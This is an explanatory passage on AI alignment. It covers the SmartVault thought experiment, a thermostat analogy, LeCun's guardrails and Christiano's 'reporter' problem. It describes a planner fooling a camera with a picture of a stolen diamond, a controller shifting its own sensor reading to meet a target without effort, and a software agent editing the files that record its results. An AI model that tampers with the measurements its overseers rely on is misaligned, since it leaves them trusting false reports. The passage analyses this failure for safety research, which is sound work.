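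In most good videos, the diamond is still there because the vault kept the thief out. But the search may also find a sequence of actions that lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks perfect and is accurate, since the camera would show a diamond, so better video forecasting would not rule out this plan. New measurements would not reveal the theft either, because the camera would keep showing the diamond, as forecast.

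A drifting thermometer can also give the tank's controller false readings without leaving any sign in the data. But nothing the controller adjusts affects the thermometer's error, so its search can't find a setting that makes the error larger.

Suppose engineers added one. Let $b$ be the number of degrees by which the controller can shift the reading, so that the measured temperature is

$$y = x + b$$

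If the objective includes a small penalty for energy use, the best way to hold the reading at 38 is to switch the heater off and raise $b$ as the tank cools. Eventually the tank reaches the temperature of its surroundings, $b$ reaches 38, and the controller meets its target without using any energy. No refinery engineer would add this input, but a software agent may have something like it by default, since the files that record its results can be on the same computer it works on.

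LeCun's design may address this problem because its guardrails take the world model's representation as input, rather than the camera's picture. A predictor that can forecast the whole trick may well represent the fact that the diamond is gone, and a guardrail that could detect that fact would reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues ask how to train such a guardrail. They imagine a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train it on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter gives the answer that the information in that state supports. Another predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can judge the case correctly, so both fit the training examples equally well. They differ when the picture is in front of the camera,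 because the second reporter then answers that the diamond is safe.

More sensors would make the trick harder. A scale under the diamond would detect the theft unless the planner also found something of the same weight to put there. In a plant, a second, independent thermometer similarly protects against a faulty one, but it only has to withstand wear, accidents and mistakes. The SmartVault's sensors would also have to withstand a search that could find a way to fool all of them at once.
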